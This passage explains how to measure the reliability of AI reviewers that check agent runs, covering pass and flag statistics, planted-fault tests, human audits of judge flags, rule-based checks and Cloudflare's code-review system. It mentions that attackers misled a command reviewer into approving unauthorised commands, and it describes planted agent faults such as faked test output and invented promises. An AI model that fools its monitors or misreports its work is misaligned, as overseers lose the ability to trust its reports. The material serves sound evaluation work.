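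If recall equals the false-alarm rate, 1 − *r* and 1 − *a* cancel and the formula gives *f*. This happens with faults the reviewer cannot see. A pass then leaves the chance of a fault at 5%, whether the reviewer flags a tenth of all runs or nine tenths.

| Reviewer | Recall | False-alarm rate | Fault after a pass, if 5% of runs are faulty | The same, if 20% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer, fault outside its view | Equal to the false-alarm rate | Any | 5% | 20% |
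| Reply-only judge, planted faults | 61.3% | 33.0% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Step judge, planted faults | 85.7% | 0% | 0.75% | 3.5% |
| Step judge, runs by a real agent | 46.2% | 8.5% | 3.0% | 12.8% |

The reply-only judge's 3% looks better than it is. To reach 3%, the judge would flag more than a third of all runs, and only about 9% of those flags would be correct. Part of the reduction also occurs because the planted faults are concentrated in refund cases, which the judge often flags even when they are sound.

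The last row uses the 60 runs in which a language model acted as the support agent. With so few runs, the 3% is a rough estimate, but it is four times the figure for planted faults. The value of a pass depends heavily on whether the test faults resemble those in actual use.

A pass from the step judge is also less reliable when the agent makes mistakes more often, even if the judge stays the same. A developer who changes the agent's model therefore has to measure the share of faulty runs again before quoting an old figure for how reliable a pass is.

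### What 100 clean runs can show

A flag has a value as well. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

fr / [fr + (1 − f)a]

The step judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs. If its true false-alarm rate is zero, every flag is correct and precision is 1.00, but a judge with a low false-alarm rate could also flag none of them. If the rate is *a*, the chance of no flags in 100 clean runs is (1 − *a*)¹⁰⁰. For *a* = 3.6% this is about 2.5%, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval, so the test cannot rule out rates up to about 3.6%.

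At that upper limit, the judge would flag about 344 of the 9,500 sound runs along with 429 of the 500 faulty ones, and precision would be only 0.55. Mohammadi gives both values and considers 100 clean runs too few to approve the judge for production. Sound runs outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate greatly reduces precision. To show a precision of at least 0.90, a tester would need an upper limit of about 0.5%, which takes roughly 735 clean runs with no false alarms.

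Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate barely affects the chance of a fault after a pass, which rises from 0.75% to 0.77% if the rate is 3.6% instead of zero. Recall therefore matters more to someone who acts on passes. False alarms on clean runs are the greater concern for someone who has to investigate every flag.

### How to test a reviewer

The most direct test of whether a reviewer responds to faults is to have it score matched pairs of sound and faulty runs, then measure the difference within each pair. Mohammadi also recommends recording whether each fault changes what the reviewer sees. If the difference is zero for faults the reviewer can't see, it needs more evidence, while a small difference for visible faults suggests a problem with the model or its instructions.

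*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists nine ways to corrupt an agent's run. A program can change an argument, remove a required one or add a meaningless one. It can also swap one tool for another, insert a call to an invented tool, drop a step, alter a tool's output, cut the run off halfway or pad it with repeated steps. In the migration, changing an argument might turn `pytest tests -q` into `pytest tests/unit -q`, and altering an output might turn two failed tests into "212 passed".

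The judge compares the original run with the corrupted one and picks the better, then does so again with the order reversed. KC reports results only for text answers, not agent runs, and the judge was a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. In English, the judge preferred the original 81.5% of the time, but it made the same choice in both orders for only 63.0% of the pairs. In Swahili, it preferred the original 66.0% of the time and made the same choice in both orders for 48.0% of the pairs. The test used ten original answers per language, and some summary figures in the text do not match the results table, so the rates are best read as a sign that order matters.

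A developer who uses these corruptions should check that each one makes the run worse, since dropping a needless lookup would improve it. Altering an output by hand can also make it inconsistent with the rest of the run, which gives the judge a clue that a real fault might not. A deployed reviewer usually sees one run, with no faultless version to compare it with, so picking the better of two runs may be easier than its actual task.

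People have to read a reviewer's objections to ordinary runs to tell whether they are any good, because planted faults cannot show this. Pisupati and colleagues had three experienced data scientists assess 1,131 steps that judging models had flagged in 225 runs of customer-service and data-science agents. The judging models were Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-120B at two levels of reasoning.

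| Judge | Flags | Right step, right reason | Right step, poor reason | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3 | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

About a quarter of the flags pointed to a real error but explained it badly. An agent that receives such a flag may repair the wrong thing, and a tester who counts only verdicts would not notice the bad explanation. Pisupati and colleagues report about 88% agreement on location and 65% on reasoning for their strongest judge. The best values are slightly lower, at 87% and 60%, when the published counts are pooled over both kinds of task.

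More reasoning helped here, in contrast to the mixed results for judges with tools. It cut GPT-OSS-120B's share of unjustified flags from 41% to 16%. Qwen3 had the smallest share of unjustified flags, but it flagged only 148 errors for the right reason, compared with 250 for GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning.

The data scientists read only runs with at least one flag and assessed only the flagged steps, so the study measures precision but not how many errors all the judges missed. Even so, each run took them 20 to 30 minutes. To estimate how many faulty runs a reviewer passes, a developer also needs people to examine a random sample of passed runs. If they find no faults in 300 runs, up to 1.2% of all passed runs could still be faulty, by the same calculation as for the clean runs.

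### Fixed rules and model judgement

Some checks do not need a model. Mohammadi's rule-based checker applies eight rules to each run on the support desk. One requires a successful eligibility check before a refund, and another requires the refund to equal the authorised amount.

| Planted fault | Eight rules | Step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 0% | 100% |
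| Requests the policy for an invented product code | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | 100% | 100% |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 18% |

The rules cost almost nothing to run and give the same answer every time, but they catch only the faults that somebody wrote rules for. The judge caught the needless lookups without a rule for them. Flagging every run that either method marked as faulty would have caught 259 of the 300 faults, only two more than the judge alone. It would still have missed 41 invented promises.

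Adding rules does not always help. Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule that requires the steps in the exact order of the script. It caught all 50 needless lookups with no false alarms on the clean runs, which follow the same script. But when a language model acted as the agent, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other eight rules had passed. In 25 of these, the agent had handed the case over more than once. In 17, it had handed the case over without checking eligibility, which the written procedure does not clearly forbid. The rule required one of several correct ways to do the job, much as the test for `get_annotation` did.

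Rules can also be too loose. The standing rule that allows every command beginning with "python" is completely predictable but lets almost anything through. Trębacz and colleagues describe their reviewer as trading some predictability for the ability to judge commands nobody foresaw. In tests, people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands the user had not authorised. OpenAI doesn't expect reviewers of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees.

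It makes sense to use rules and the reviewer model for the questions each can answer. For the migration, a rule can confirm that the database address is on a list of private copies and that the last test run used the delivered version of the code. The model can judge whether the tests would reveal the breakage the user is worried about. If they disagree about the address, the rule's result should stand, because a persuasive explanation does not change where the command will connect.

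### The stated limits of a deployed reviewer

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the internet company's system for checking proposed code changes, which combines rules and models. Up to seven specialised reviewers examine a change for security, performance and other qualities, and they can read and search the surrounding code. A coordinating model then removes duplicate findings, discards weak ones and decides whether to approve the change.

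Fixed rules determine what these models see. A filter removes lists of exact library versions, compressed files and files that a tool has marked as generated. Cloudflare had to exempt database migrations, because migration tools often mark their scripts as generated even though the scripts change the database's structure. Without that exemption, the script that adds the "region" column might never have reached a reviewer. Another rule sends small changes to a single reviewer and the coordinator. Under the simplified code Cloudflare published, a one-line change to a database address would count as small unless the file's path looked security-related.

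Cloudflare biased the system towards approval. A single warning does not block a change, and Cloudflare instructs the security reviewer to ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. A person can force an approval by writing "break glass". Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes, at an average cost of $1.19 per review. Engineers used the override 288 times in that period, for 0.6% of changes.

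The low rate shows that the system seldom obstructs engineers enough for them to override it. It does not measure false alarms, because most findings do not block anything and engineers may ignore a wrong comment. It also does not measure how many faults the reviewers missed. Cloudflare says the system flags real bugs with impressive accuracy but publishes neither recall nor precision.

Cloudflare says its model reviewers do not replace human review. They lack the full history of why engineers designed a system a certain way, and they struggle to judge whether a change moves it in the right direction. Some of that history could go into the project's written instructions, but people have to choose the direction.

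The reviewers can also notice that a change alters a service's guaranteed behaviour, but they cannot confirm that every program relying on the old behaviour has been updated. A company needs a list of those programs and a way to test them for that, and a better reviewer prompt cannot provide either. The import script that depends on the customer table is a small example of this problem.

Some bugs depend on timing. For example, two processes may work correctly a thousand times and then block each other when their steps happen to coincide. A reviewer model can spot a missing lock in the code, but not every way a system can stall. Repeated tests under heavy load make such a bug more likely to appear before release, but some appear only in real use, so someone has to keep monitoring the system after approval.
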